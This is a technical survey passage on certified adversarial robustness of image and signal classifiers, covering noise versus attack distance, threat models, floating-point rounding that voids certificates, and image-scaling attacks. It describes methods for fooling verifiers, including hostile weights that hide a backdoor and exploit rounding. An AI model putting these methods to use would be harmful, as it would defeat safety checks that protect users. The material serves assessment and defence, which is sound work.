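A fault doesn't look for the network's weakest direction, and this makes a large difference when an input has thousands of values. Take a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images and an image at an L2 distance of r from the boundary. If each value receives independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, the probability that the answer changes is

Φ(−r/σ).

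With r = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, that probability is about one in 3.5 million. The noise typically has an L2 length of 5.5, eleven times the distance an attacker needs, but it is spread over 3,072 directions. It usually moves the image only about 0.1 along the direction that leads most directly to the decision boundary, while an attacker puts the whole change into that direction.

The formula also gives the distance to the boundary from the error rate under noise. If noise with σ = 0.1 changes the answer 1% of the time, the boundary is 0.23 away, so there is an adversarial example about 24 times closer to the original image than the typical noisy image is. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Gilmer, 2019) argues that real image classifiers behave similarly, and that errors on attacked images and errors on noisy ones have the same underlying cause. If so, work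 on either should help with the other, and measuring error under noise is an easy first check on a defence.

With a ball certificate, the chance that a random fault changes the answer is at most the chance that it moves the input outside the ball. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has a certificate for an L∞ radius of 8/255. If the camera noise has a standard deviation of one step (1/255), some value moves by more than 8 steps in about four of every trillion noisy copies, so the certificate covers almost all of them. With a standard deviation of two steps, that happens in about 18% of copies. The certificate does not cover those copies, although the network may classify every one of them correctly.

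If a tester can simulate the fault, sampling is usually better than a certificate. When 3,000 random noisy copies of an input all get the same answer, the chance of a different one is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. The certificate is more useful when the acceptable failure rate is extremely low, since showing a rate below one in a billion by sampling would take about three billion runs. It is also more useful when engineers know the limit of a fault but not its pattern, for example when a data sheet states that calibration errors never exceed two steps per value.

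Fog, dirt and motion blur are also faults, but they change many pixel values by large amounts, so the resulting image falls outside any small ball around the original. Checking robustness to them requires a semantic certificate or, where no good formula describes the change, tests on recorded images.

### Comparing a threat model with a certified set

The comparison is easier if someone writes the threat model first, without looking at what the verifier can prove. It then takes six steps.

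1. List each attacker, what they would gain, and the cheapest ways they could get it. Add the faults that need no attacker.
2. For each entry, ask where the input comes from. If the attacker creates it from scratch, no certificate around a test input applies.
3. Translate the change into the numbers that the network receives, and find its largest distance from the original in the certificate's norm. If that is more than the radius, the certificate doesn't cover the entry.
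4. Do the same for changes that can occur together.
5. Look for certified changes that nobody on the list could make. They make the proof harder and add no protection against the listed threats.
6. For each entry that the certificate doesn't cover, name another certificate, a test or a safeguard outside the network. Otherwise, record the risk as accepted.

Suppose a road-sign classifier receives colour crops of 32 × 32 pixels, and each certificate covers a correctly classified test image with an L∞ radius of 8/255.

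| Threat or fault | Largest change to one value | Covered? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera noise, standard deviation of 1 step | Almost never above 8 steps | Yes | Nothing needed |
| Even darkening by 3% of the range | 8 steps | Yes | Nothing needed |
| Dusk, darkening by 20% of the range | 51 steps | No | A brightness certificate |
| Crop shifted by one pixel | Up to 255 steps at an edge | No | A certificate for shifts |
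| Sticker of 5 × 5 pixels | Up to 255 steps | No | A patch certificate |
| The same sticker at dusk | Up to 255 steps | No | A joint proof, or tests |
| Bag over the sign, or sign knocked down | Up to 255 steps | No | Map data |
| A sign that the network already misreads | None | No | Higher clean accuracy |
| Intruder in the camera's software | Up to 255 steps | No | Access control |

The certificate covers two of the nine entries, and both are faults. The intruder is the only attacker on the list who could make every change in the ball, but someone who can write to the network's input could replace the whole picture and has no reason to stop at 8 steps. For this classifier, a patch certificate and a brightness certificate would probably be a better use of computing time than a larger L∞ radius.

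The result would be different in a system that enforces the limit. Suppose a service accepts an edited image only if every value is within 8 steps of an approved original. An attacker can then submit any image in the L∞ ball around that original, so a certificate for the original at 8/255 covers exactly the inputs that can reach the network.

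## Rounding errors and software faults that void a certificate

The proof behind a certificate usually treats the network as a function of real numbers. The program that runs the network uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so it rounds after almost every operation. The program can therefore change its answer inside the certified ball even when the proof is correct.

Single precision, a common format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits of each number. The number 2²⁴ + 1 needs 25, so the computer rounds it to 2²⁴, and the sum

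2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

comes out as 0. In double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, the result is 1. Single precision also gives 1 if the program does the subtraction first. A network adds up hundreds or thousands of products for each unit, and the order depends on the software library and the hardware. Two machines with the same weights can therefore compute slightly different scores.

A certificate can be false because the program that issues it (the certifier) has a bug or makes rounding errors, or because of rounding errors in the deployed network.

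### Rounding in the verifier

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a network that exploits the order of addition. At some inputs, one of its units adds ω, −ω and 1, where ω is larger than 2⁵³. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1. MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, passes the sum to a general-purpose solver, which may add in a different order and get 0. MIPVerify then misses every input at which the unit is active. With each of three solvers and at every setting tried, it reported that no counterexample existed, although the network changed its answer inside the ball.

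A weight of 2⁵⁴ would look suspicious, so Zombori and colleagues also spread it over as many as 50 layers, where an average factor of about 2.1 per layer is enough. They used the same trick to hide a backdoor in an MNIST classifier that activates when the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, which never happens in the dataset. Very small changes to the weights disable this attack, but the researchers expect that others exist.

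Rounding can also make a computed radius too large. The linear classifier 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 6 has an L2 radius of exactly 1/5 at (1, 1), but the single-precision number nearest to 1/5 is about 0.200000003, so a ball of that radius extends just past the decision boundary. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for counterexamples in such gaps. They succeeded in over 50% of attempts on random linear classifiers and in up to 15% on an MNIST network. These rates use distances that were also rounded, but the rates stayed above zero, though lower, when each distance had a guaranteed upper limit.

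Most of these counterexamples are harmless in practice because they lie almost exactly at the certified distance. Subtracting a small constant from every radius does not make the certificates sound, because the error grows with the number of inputs and operations. Jin and colleagues still found attacks within some radii after subtracting 0.1. They recommend using interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper limit at every step, and reporting the lower limit of the radius.

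### Rounding in the deployed network

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked ordinary trained networks that MIPVerify had certified:

1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify can only just certify it.
2. Use the verifier to find the point in the ball where the margin is lowest, which is now almost zero.
3. Add random changes of up to 0.0000002 to that point, without leaving the ball, until the running network gives a different answer.

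The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, which paired each of 64 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 with five ways of computing the same convolutions in the software library PyTorch. Winograd convolution, a faster method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82 successes.

The darkened images matter because they leave the proof no margin for rounding error. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, so its looser bounds gave some protection against rounding. But when Jia and Rinard also chose the network's weights and architecture, they found counterexamples to CROWN's certificates for all five implementations.

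### Rounding the noise in randomized smoothing

In randomized smoothing, rounding also affects the step that adds noise to the input. Voráček and Hein (2022) showed in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* that the rounded sum can reveal which input the noise was added to. Their base classifier takes one number, subtracts 210/255, adds it back and returns 1 if the result is unchanged. With σ = 0.5, it returns 1 for practically all noisy copies of 210/255 but for only 46% of the noisy copies of 0.

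The usual procedure with 100,000 samples therefore certifies a radius of 1.9 around 210/255. But the smoothed classifier predicts the other class at 0, which is only 0.82 away. Voráček and Hein extended this to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images sorted into two classes. Certified accuracy was 100% at an L2 radius of 3, although every image had a counterexample within a distance of 1.

Their repair rounds each noisy value to a whole pixel step before it enters the network. The program draws these whole numbers directly from random bits, using probabilities computed to high precision, so it never adds rounded noise to an image. On CIFAR-10, this took 9.87 seconds per image, compared with 9.82 for the usual procedure, when all images shared one set of noise samples. Sharing samples means that errors on different images are no longer independent. The deployed system must also include the rounding step, because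 it is part of the certified classifier.

For ordinary trained networks, the repair hardly changed the results. At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.5, both procedures gave a certified accuracy of 50.2% on 500 images. This suggests that published smoothing results for such networks are about right, though it doesn't prove that any individual certificate is valid.

### Bugs in the certifier

GloRo is a library for training networks and certifying them with a Lipschitz constant. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found two bugs and a rounding fault in GloRo's certifier.

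The first bug affected networks with small weights. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last layer. These changes cancel out, so the network became no more robust. But GloRo computed a Lipschitz constant that was far too small and reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 radius of 1.58. An attack found counterexamples for 8,682 of the certified images. An assessor could have doubted the result without running an attack, because certified accuracy at such a large radius is normally well below clean accuracy, especially for a network without robust training.

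The second bug made GloRo certify any input whose class scores were all equal. Such an input lies on the decision boundary, so its radius should be zero. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that gives every class a score of zero, and GloRo would certify it at any radius. The rounding fault had a similar effect on networks with extremely small weights, for which GloRo computed a Lipschitz constant of exactly 0.

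GloRo also estimated the largest stretch of each layer by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a number that is too small to be a bound. Training that only pushes weight matrices towards orthogonality also loses the strict Lipschitz bound because, as Brau and colleagues note, the resulting matrices are only close to orthogonal. If a certifier uses a constant of 1 for each of 20 layers but the true constants are 1.01, the radius it computes can be 22% too large.

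Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose built-in verifier checks proofs about the code. Their certifier uses exact fractions to tighten an upper bound on each layer's stretch, so neither these bugs nor its own rounding can make it issue a false certificate. But the theorem covers only a network that also computes exactly, and the deployed network still rounds.

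### Ordinary weights and hostile weights

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether that remaining gap matters. Lipschitz certificates are usually conservative, so their margin might have been large enough to cover the rounding error.

Murray collected 30 false certificates in single precision for each of three naturally trained networks, one each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST (a set of clothing pictures). The certificates' radii were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to be of practical interest. A second search, limited to 8-bit images, whose values are whole multiples of 1/255, found no false certificates at the standard L2 radii of 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. The search was an attack, so it could have missed some.

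The result changed when an adversary chose the weights. Murray added one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. This left the Lipschitz constant unchanged and hardly affected the exact scores, but greatly increased the rounding errors.

The small network from the section on verifiers shows why. Its margin is m = h₂ − h₁ − 0.4, and the claim at (1.0, 0.5) is true for an L∞ radius of 0.29. Suppose the network adds one million to the input of both ReLUs and subtracts it again before computing the margin. In exact arithmetic, the margin is still at least 0.02 throughout the ball. But single-precision numbers near one million are 1/16 apart. At the input (1.0, 0.21), rounding takes h₁ from 0.79 to 0.8125 and h₂ from 1.21 to 1.1875. The computed margin is −0.025, so the program's answer changes inside the certified ball.

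Murray's altered MNIST network had 98.33% clean accuracy, down from 98.40% before the change. The formally verified certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3, but the search found counterexamples to 24 of these certificates (0.25%). With somewhat larger constants, it found counterexamples to 204 certificates on Fashion MNIST (2.5%) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9%). These counts are lower bounds, and every counterexample was an ordinary 8-bit image.

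An attacker can also build a network that behaves abnormally only in environments with a particular precision or order of addition. Researchers demonstrated this in 2025 with networks that misled every verifier tested, including ones with proofs of soundness. A soundness proof therefore doesn't establish that the certificate holds in the environment where the network runs.

### Adding rounding to the proof

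A larger Lipschitz constant can't solve the problem. Rounding can move a score by a fixed amount even when two inputs are almost identical, so the computed scores have no Lipschitz constant. Murray's method instead keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and bounds the rounding error separately. With L as the Lipschitz constant of the exact margin, the new test is

computed margin at x − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

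The computed margin at x differs from the exact one by at most E₁. Between x and any other point x′ in the ball, the exact margin changes by at most Lε. At x′, the computed margin differs from the exact one by at most E₂. The proof combines these three bounds to relate the computed margin at x to the computed margin at x′. The test has to pass for every competing class.

The program calculates the error bounds layer by layer. Each layer can amplify the error it receives and adds rounding errors in proportion to the size of its numbers. The program also checks that no number in the network can become too large for the format.

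The new method rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches and certified nothing for the altered networks at the standard radii. The table shows how much it reduced certified accuracy on naturally trained networks. For the last column, the certifier also ran each network in double precision, which tightens the bounds by measuring part of the error.

| Images | L2 radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Single precision | Single precision, with measurements |
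|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes from the task rather than the size of the network. Another network with the same hidden layers lost less than one point on handwritten characters. The bound on rounding error grows with the length of the input vector, while Lε depends on the radius. A CIFAR-10 image is about 207 times as long as the radius, compared with 35 times for the handwritten characters. ImageNet vectors are roughly seven times as long as CIFAR-10 vectors, so the loss at the same radius would probably be greater.

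Certification took at most 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop. Bounding the layers' stretch for the CIFAR-10 network took 19.5 seconds, compared with tens of hours using exact fractions. Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a proof-checking program, but the certifier's Python code has no such proof, so bugs like GloRo's remain possible.

Few other verifiers account for rounding in the deployed network. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. Their results in the verification competition are therefore proofs about idealised networks only if rounding in the verifiers' calculations did not make those results wrong. GPUPoly, a verifier that can account for single-precision rounding, certified 41.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under exact arithmetic but only 3.0% after Murray included most of the rounding.

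### Quantized networks

Developers often quantize a network, which means storing its numbers with fewer digits to save memory and time. This changes the weights, so a certificate for the original network doesn't cover the quantized one. In the small example, rounding the constant 0.4 to the nearest quarter gives 0.5, and the largest certifiable L∞ radius falls from just under 0.3 to just under 0.25.

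Lower precision also makes rounding errors larger. Murray found false certificates in half precision, which keeps 11 binary digits, at radii of about 0.0004 to 0.009. These radii are thousands of times larger than those in single precision. At the standard radii, neither Murray's method nor GPUPoly could certify any image in half precision.

Quantizing weights and activations can instead remove the uncertainty caused by rounding errors. Jia and Rinard point out that if every activation is a multiple of one step size and every weight a multiple of another, each exact sum of their products is a multiple of the two step sizes multiplied together. If the computer's error is always less than half that multiplied step size, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum, whatever the order of addition.

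The verifier then has to model the quantized network's rounding. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) does this bit by bit for fixed-point numbers, which always have the same number of digits after the point. For floating-point formats with a fixed range of exponents, it shows that verification needs at most an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the problem, though it could still take an impractical amount of time.

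### Checking the deployed program

An assessor can look for these faults in the following order.

1. **Same computation.** Confirm that the deployed weights are identical to the certified ones, and record the precision, hardware, software version and order of operations. If the certificate depends on any of these, changing it means certifying again. A library may choose a different convolution method on a different graphics card, even with the same weights.
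2. **Enough slack.** For each certificate, compare the amount by which the margin exceeds the certifier's requirement with a proven bound on rounding error. If no such bound is available, compare single- and double-precision scores at many points in the ball, and treat the result as a test. Checking only the centre is not enough. In the example with one million added, the hidden values at the centre are exact, and the error appears only elsewhere.
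3. **An attack on the running code.** Search the certified balls for counterexamples using the deployed program, and check their distances in exact arithmetic. Give the certifier some cases with known answers too, such as tied scores and a network that is known not to be robust. A small sample can easily miss a problem: an attack on 100 randomly chosen certificates for Murray's altered MNIST network would miss all 24 known false ones about 78% of the time.
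4. **Origin of the weights.** Find out who trained the network and whether anyone could have changed it afterwards. If the weights come from someone who benefits from the certificate, results for naturally trained networks offer little reassurance. The assessor should then require a proof that includes the deployed program's rounding, or retrain the network from a trusted starting point.

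## Cameras, resizing and other steps before the network

A certificate covers changes to the numbers that enter the network, but most real changes happen earlier, in the scene, the camera or an image file. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps in between for autonomous vehicle cameras. The table lists the usual steps, though their order varies, and whether one can carry a certified radius back through each.

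| Step | What happens | Carrying a radius back |
|---|---|---|
| Lens | Focuses the light, and may add blur or dirt | Needs a physical model |
| Sensor | Measures one colour at each pixel and turns the readings into whole numbers | Needs a physical model |
| Image processing | Fills in the missing colours, removes noise, adjusts tones and shortens each value to 8 bits | Hard, because the details depend on the manufacturer |
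| Compression | Discards detail that people rarely notice | No useful limit for JPEG |
| Cropping | Keeps one part of the image | Possible if the crop is fixed |
| Resizing | Computes fewer or more pixels from the old ones | Possible |
| Normalisation | Subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation | Possible if both are fixed |
| Network input | The network receives the numbers | Certificates usually attach here |

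Security researchers have rarely studied the middle of this chain. Of the 42 security papers that Kühr and colleagues reviewed, only five concern the layer that contains image processing, scaling and compression.

### Carrying a radius back through one step

Suppose a step T turns the image x into T(x) and never enlarges the distance between two images by more than a factor of K, its Lipschitz constant. If the network has a certified radius r around T(x), then for every x′ within r/K of x,

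‖T(x′) − T(x)‖ ≤ K‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r,

so the answer stays the same. For several steps in a row, the constants multiply. The product can be pessimistic, and if the steps are linear, a verifier can often do better by treating them as extra layers in front of the network.

Averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels halves an image's width and height. If no pixel changes by more than ε, no average does either, so K = 1 for L∞ and the radius stays the same. For L2, the worst change moves all four pixels of a block by the same amount a. This change has length 2a and moves the average by a, so K = 1/2 and the radius doubles. An L2 radius of 0.5 on a 32 × 32 image becomes 1.0 on the 64 × 64 original. The guarantee per value is no stronger, because the larger image has four times as many values. In either image, a change as large as the radius, spread evenly, moves each value by about 2.3 steps.

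Bicubic resizing computes each new value from 16 old ones, and some of the weights are negative. When one common version halves an image without smoothing it first, the weights in each direction are −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. They add up to 1, so brightening every pixel equally brightens the resized image by the same amount. But an attacker can cause a larger change by raising the pixels with positive weights and lowering those with negative ones. For L∞, K is therefore the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 1.25 in one direction and 1.25², or about 1.56, in two. A radius of 8/255 on the resized image guarantees only 5.1/255 on the original. Another common version uses −3/32 and 19/32, which reduces the guarantee to 4.2/255.

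Normalisation mainly changes the units. Dividing by a standard deviation of 0.225 multiplies every change by 4.44, so a radius of 8/255 in normalised units is 0.225 × 8/255 = 1.8/255 in pixel units, which is too small to let a pixel change by two steps. A paper that omits the units can appear to certify a ball more than four times its real size. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) normalises CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet but not MNIST, so a reader may have to check the units for each dataset. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a study of attacks on financial charts, handles this well by fixing the limit in pixel units and converting it for each channel, because channels can have different standard deviations.

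### Normalising each input by its own statistics

Some systems normalize each input with its own mean and standard deviation instead of fixed values. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) studies such a system at the particle physics laboratory CERN. Its network reads signals from two radiation monitors and helps operators align the crystals that steer stray particles out of the beam. The system shifts and scales each stretch of signal to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

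No single K works for this step, because an almost flat signal has a standard deviation close to zero, and dividing by it greatly amplifies even a tiny change. A ball around the normalised signal also contains inputs that the system can never produce, such as those whose mean is not 0 because one value has changed slightly. A counterexample in that ball may be impossible in practice.

Fink and colleagues used attacks to measure how much this matters. When they attacked the normalised numbers directly, only 9.5% of the 296 test signals withstood the attack. They then converted each successful attack back into a signal and checked whether it was physically plausible and still changed the answer. By that measure, 76.7% of the signals withstood the attack. When they used an attack designed for the whole system, 79.4% withstood it. They did not attempt a certificate, because verifiers would need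 special bounds for the variance, square root and division in the normalisation step.

### Steps where a tiny change causes a jump

Rounding has no finite K. Values of 100.49 and 100.51 steps become 100 and 101, so a difference of 0.02 grows fiftyfold. Rounding does little harm to an L∞ certificate whose radius is a whole number of steps, since two values at most 8 steps apart are still at most 8 steps apart after rounding. A radius of 2.3 steps shrinks to 2, because values 2.3 steps apart can be 3 steps apart after rounding.

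JPEG compression does more damage because it rounds wave patterns instead of individual pixels. It describes each 8 × 8 block as a sum of these patterns and rounds the strength of each one to a multiple of a fixed number. If a strength lies near the midpoint between two multiples, a tiny change to one pixel can make the rounded value jump from one multiple to the other, which alters the pattern across the whole block. At quality 75, with the example table for brightness in the JPEG standard, the largest possible jump for a single block has an L2 length of about 1, as large as the largest radius customarily used for CIFAR-10.

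Compression also moves the centre of the ball. *MissClick* (2026) tests models that find the right place to click in a screenshot. JPEG at quality 75 lowered one model's accuracy on unattacked images from 84.2% to 79.3%, and another's from 88.3% to 87.5%. A certificate centred on the uncompressed screenshot does not cover these errors. Compression also cut the success rate of the paper's untargeted attack on the first model from 75% to below 21%. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) proposed JPEG as a defence for this reason. However, the attack in *MissClick* did not account for compression, and one that did might succeed more often.

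Automatic exposure lets one part of an image affect all the others. Suppose a sticker turns 2% of the frame from black to white, raising the average brightness from 0.40 to 0.42. If the camera brings the average back to 0.40, it darkens the whole image by about 5%, and a pixel at 200 falls to about 190. A patch certificate doesn't cover these changes outside the patch. Many cameras also choose from a list of fixed exposure settings, so a slight change in the scene can make the exposure jump from one setting to the next.

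A detector that chooses the crop can jump too. If two boxes have nearly equal scores, a tiny change to the image can make the system crop a different object. Croft (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, found that attack patterns interfered with the program that locates the face, which weakened the attacks even when the attacker knew the model. Such interference isn't guaranteed to help the defender in other cases. A certificate for the whole system would need proof that the box moves by at most, say, two pixels and that the classifier tolerates all such shifts combined with the pixel changes.

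### Image-scaling attacks

Some resizing methods ignore most of the image. A program that shrinks an image to an eighth of its width and height may keep only one pixel in 64. An attacker who changes only the kept pixels controls the entire small image. People looking at the full-size image see little or no difference, but the network receives a different picture. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) introduced this attack, and *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) notes that it works regardless of the model, because it targets the resizing step, before the model runs.

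The rule for carrying a radius back to the large image still holds. If resizing keeps one pixel in 64, K = 1, and an L2 radius of 0.5 on the small image is also 0.5 on the large one. The attack makes large changes to the few pixels that are kept, so the attacked image lies far outside that ball. Averaging each 8 × 8 block instead gives K = 1/8 and a radius of 4.0. Averaging also largely prevents the attack, because the attacker has to change the average of every block, which people would notice.

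*Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) listed the default resizing in the software libraries TensorFlow and OpenCV as vulnerable. Another library, scikit-image, smoothed images before resizing by default. An assessor should therefore record the resizing method and its settings, as well as the output size. According to *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), many earlier attack tests skipped the resizing and cropping that models normally use, which can make the models look more vulnerable than they are.

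### What 8-bit images change

Each number in an 8-bit image can take only 256 values, so an L∞ ball contains a finite number of such images. If the centre is an 8-bit image, any radius from 2/255 up to but not including 3/255 gives the same set of images, and a radius below 1/255 gives only the centre.

A robustness claim can be true for these images and false for the full ball. The linear classifier 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 6 reaches its boundary at an L∞ distance of 1/7 from (1, 1). If each coordinate must be a multiple of 0.1, the lowest score among inputs less than 0.2 away is 0.3, at (0.9, 0.9), so the claim holds for every ε below 0.2 instead of only below 1/7.

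The same rounding can also make attacks fail. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) examined 35 attack methods and found that almost all of them produce values between the steps. Some of the resulting images no longer fool the network once saved as ordinary image files. Rounding matters most when the changes are small. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that it rarely stops a simple attack that changes values by 10%, but does affect the paper's own attacks, which make much smaller changes.

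A certificate can rely on inputs being limited to 8-bit values only if the system enforces that format. A service that accepts lists of decimal numbers doesn't, and resizing an image after the file is opened creates values between the 8-bit steps (the average of four 8-bit values is a multiple of a quarter step). *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) makes the system round its inputs, then runs the network on every possible rounded input. With three inputs of 256 levels each, that takes about 17 million runs. Running the deployed program also accounts for rounding errors inside the network. The method is infeasible for images, since even an L∞ ball of radius 1/255 around a CIFAR-10 image can contain 3³⁰⁷² different 8-bit images.

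### Describing changes at the camera

One can also start with a physical change and work out which images it produces, instead of carrying a radius back. The most recent example, *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026), samples such changes rather than covering them all. It moves and turns a robot's camera at random within fixed limits on three distances and three angles, then measures the largest resulting change in the robot's movements. This gives a probabilistic guarantee for camera positions drawn in the same way, but an attacker could choose a position that changes the movements more.

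Durand and colleagues cover every camera position in a range, for flat scenes, but their results depend heavily on how wide the range is. They certify 76% of MNIST images for sideways turns of up to 1°, 25% for up to 5°, and 0% for up to 10°. They take the software that corrects lens distortion as given, so it needs a separate check.

For scenes that aren't flat, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a benchmark called MetaRoom, which uses a dense three-dimensional scan of each room. The scan gives the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during a tiny camera movement. A verifier can then treat the problem like an L∞ ball with a different radius for every pixel. This is sound but loose, because it includes combinations of pixel values that no single camera position produces.

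*Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) extends the proof past the network's output. It covers both a network that finds key points on an object and the calculation that turns those points into the object's position and orientation. The perturbation set contains every mixture of a clean image and several altered versions, such as images that are darker, blurred or show dust on the lens. It does not include camera movement.

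### Whether a certified component makes the system safer

In a vehicle, the network's answer changes what the camera sees next. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) writes this loop as

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, C(P(s_t))),

where s_t is the state of the vehicle at time t, P is the camera, C is the network that controls the vehicle and f is the physics. A safety proof has to follow the loop over many steps, and nobody has an exact formula for P. Researchers therefore replace the camera with a model of it.

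Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, did this for a simulated car that brakes for an obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 image, and another sets the brakes 20 times a second. A third, small network replaces the camera and generates the image for any distance and any lighting within a stated range. They divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With colour images, they proved 4,677 cells safe, found failures in 3,498 and left 1,825 open, nearly all because the analysis hadn't reached them yet. With an earlier greyscale camera model, they settled every cell, which took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor.

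These proofs hold for the drawn images, but no proof connects those images to ones from a camera. A local robustness certificate could in principle provide that connection if every real image lay within the certified radius of the drawn one. But the colour model's typical error is 0.118 per value. Over 3,072 values, that is an L2 distance of about 6.5 (or 3.3 if the values run from −1 to 1), which is several times any commonly used radius.

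A more accurate network can also be harder to verify. Akinwande and colleagues used a distance network with an average error of 0.38 metres. A larger one had an average error of 0.17 metres, but in about ten hours of computation they could verify only 10 cells with it, compared with 120 for the less accurate network.

These proofs don't use local robustness certificates, so they don't show whether certifying the vision network helps. More direct evidence comes from *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), which puts a certified vision model inside a driving controller. On one driving dataset, a measure of the controller's instability under attack was 61.5 with an undefended model and 6.8 with the certified one. This result doesn't show any benefit in ordinary driving. Mangal and colleagues call the question relatively unexplored. The link they cite between robustness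 and accuracy is only a correlation, and both could be more common on easy images.

A perception contract provides a clearer link by stating how far the vision system's estimate can be from the truth in each situation without making the controller unsafe. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses such contracts to correct estimates that would violate them. A certificate can help show that a system meets its contract. Suppose the controller tolerates a distance error of 1 metre, and the estimate for a recorded image is off by 0.4 metres. If a certificate shows that the estimate moves by at most 0.5 metres over the perturbation set, and the true distance stays the same, the error never exceeds 0.9 metres. This requires a certificate for a numerical output instead of a class.

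The value of a certificate also depends on when errors occur. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) found that the same rate of perception failures does more harm on open road than at intersections when speed is high, but less when speed is low. Certified accuracy weights all inputs equally, so two networks with the same certified accuracy can differ in safety.

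A local certificate also treats each input separately, while a controller may be able to ignore one wrong frame but not a long run of them. Fink and colleagues found a single small disturbance that changed the network's answer on a series of overlapping segments of a signal. An attacker who can do that defeats any safeguard that relies on neighbouring answers being independent.

Another approach replaces both the camera and the vision network with a table of measured error rates. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) built such a table from 11,108 images for an experimental aircraft taxiing system and used it to compute the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. They suggested local robustness for filtering out unreliable images but couldn't use ready-made checks, partly because their network outputs numbers instead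 of classes and they lacked its training data. Their probabilities hold only if the aircraft encounters the same mix of conditions as in the images. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) relaxes this requirement by using a separate table for each condition and computing a bound on the error probability that holds however the conditions change.

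Few researchers have tested such effects on real roads. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) tests the same disturbances on recorded data, then on hardware, and then on a moving vehicle, and notes that little earlier work did so. Simulation is a cheaper way to estimate how much a certificate adds to a particular system's safety. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) inserts errors directly into the output of a simulated car's vision system and records collisions and the distance to the nearest vehicle. A developer could insert only the errors that a certificate rules out. If they cause no collisions, the certificate adds little to that system's safety.

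## From certified test inputs to inputs that were never tested

A deployed network mostly receives inputs that nobody has certified. If a new input lies inside a ball that a verifier has certified, the existing proof covers it. Otherwise, a developer can use the test set to estimate how often the network's predictions on such inputs would be correct and certifiable, or compute a new certificate for each input.

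### Inside a certified ball

Suppose x has a certified radius r, and x′ lies at distance d from x, with d smaller than r. Every point within r − d of x′ is within r of x, so x′ has a certified radius of at least r − d without any new computation.

The inherited radius can equal the true radius or be much smaller. The linear classifier 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 6 has an L2 radius of 0.2 at (1, 1). The points (0.94, 0.92) and (1.06, 1.08) are both 0.1 from (1, 1), so both inherit a radius of 0.1. The first is exactly 0.1 from the decision boundary, but the second is 0.3 from it.

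If two certified balls overlap, the network gives the same answer throughout both, because they share a point. *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2022) uses this to enlarge the radii from randomized smoothing. Cohen and colleagues' radius is the largest that can be proved from the votes at x alone, but votes at a neighbouring point add information. Suppose x has a radius of 0.3 and a point 0.2 away has a radius of 0.6. The larger ball contains the smaller one, so the radius at x can be increased to 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

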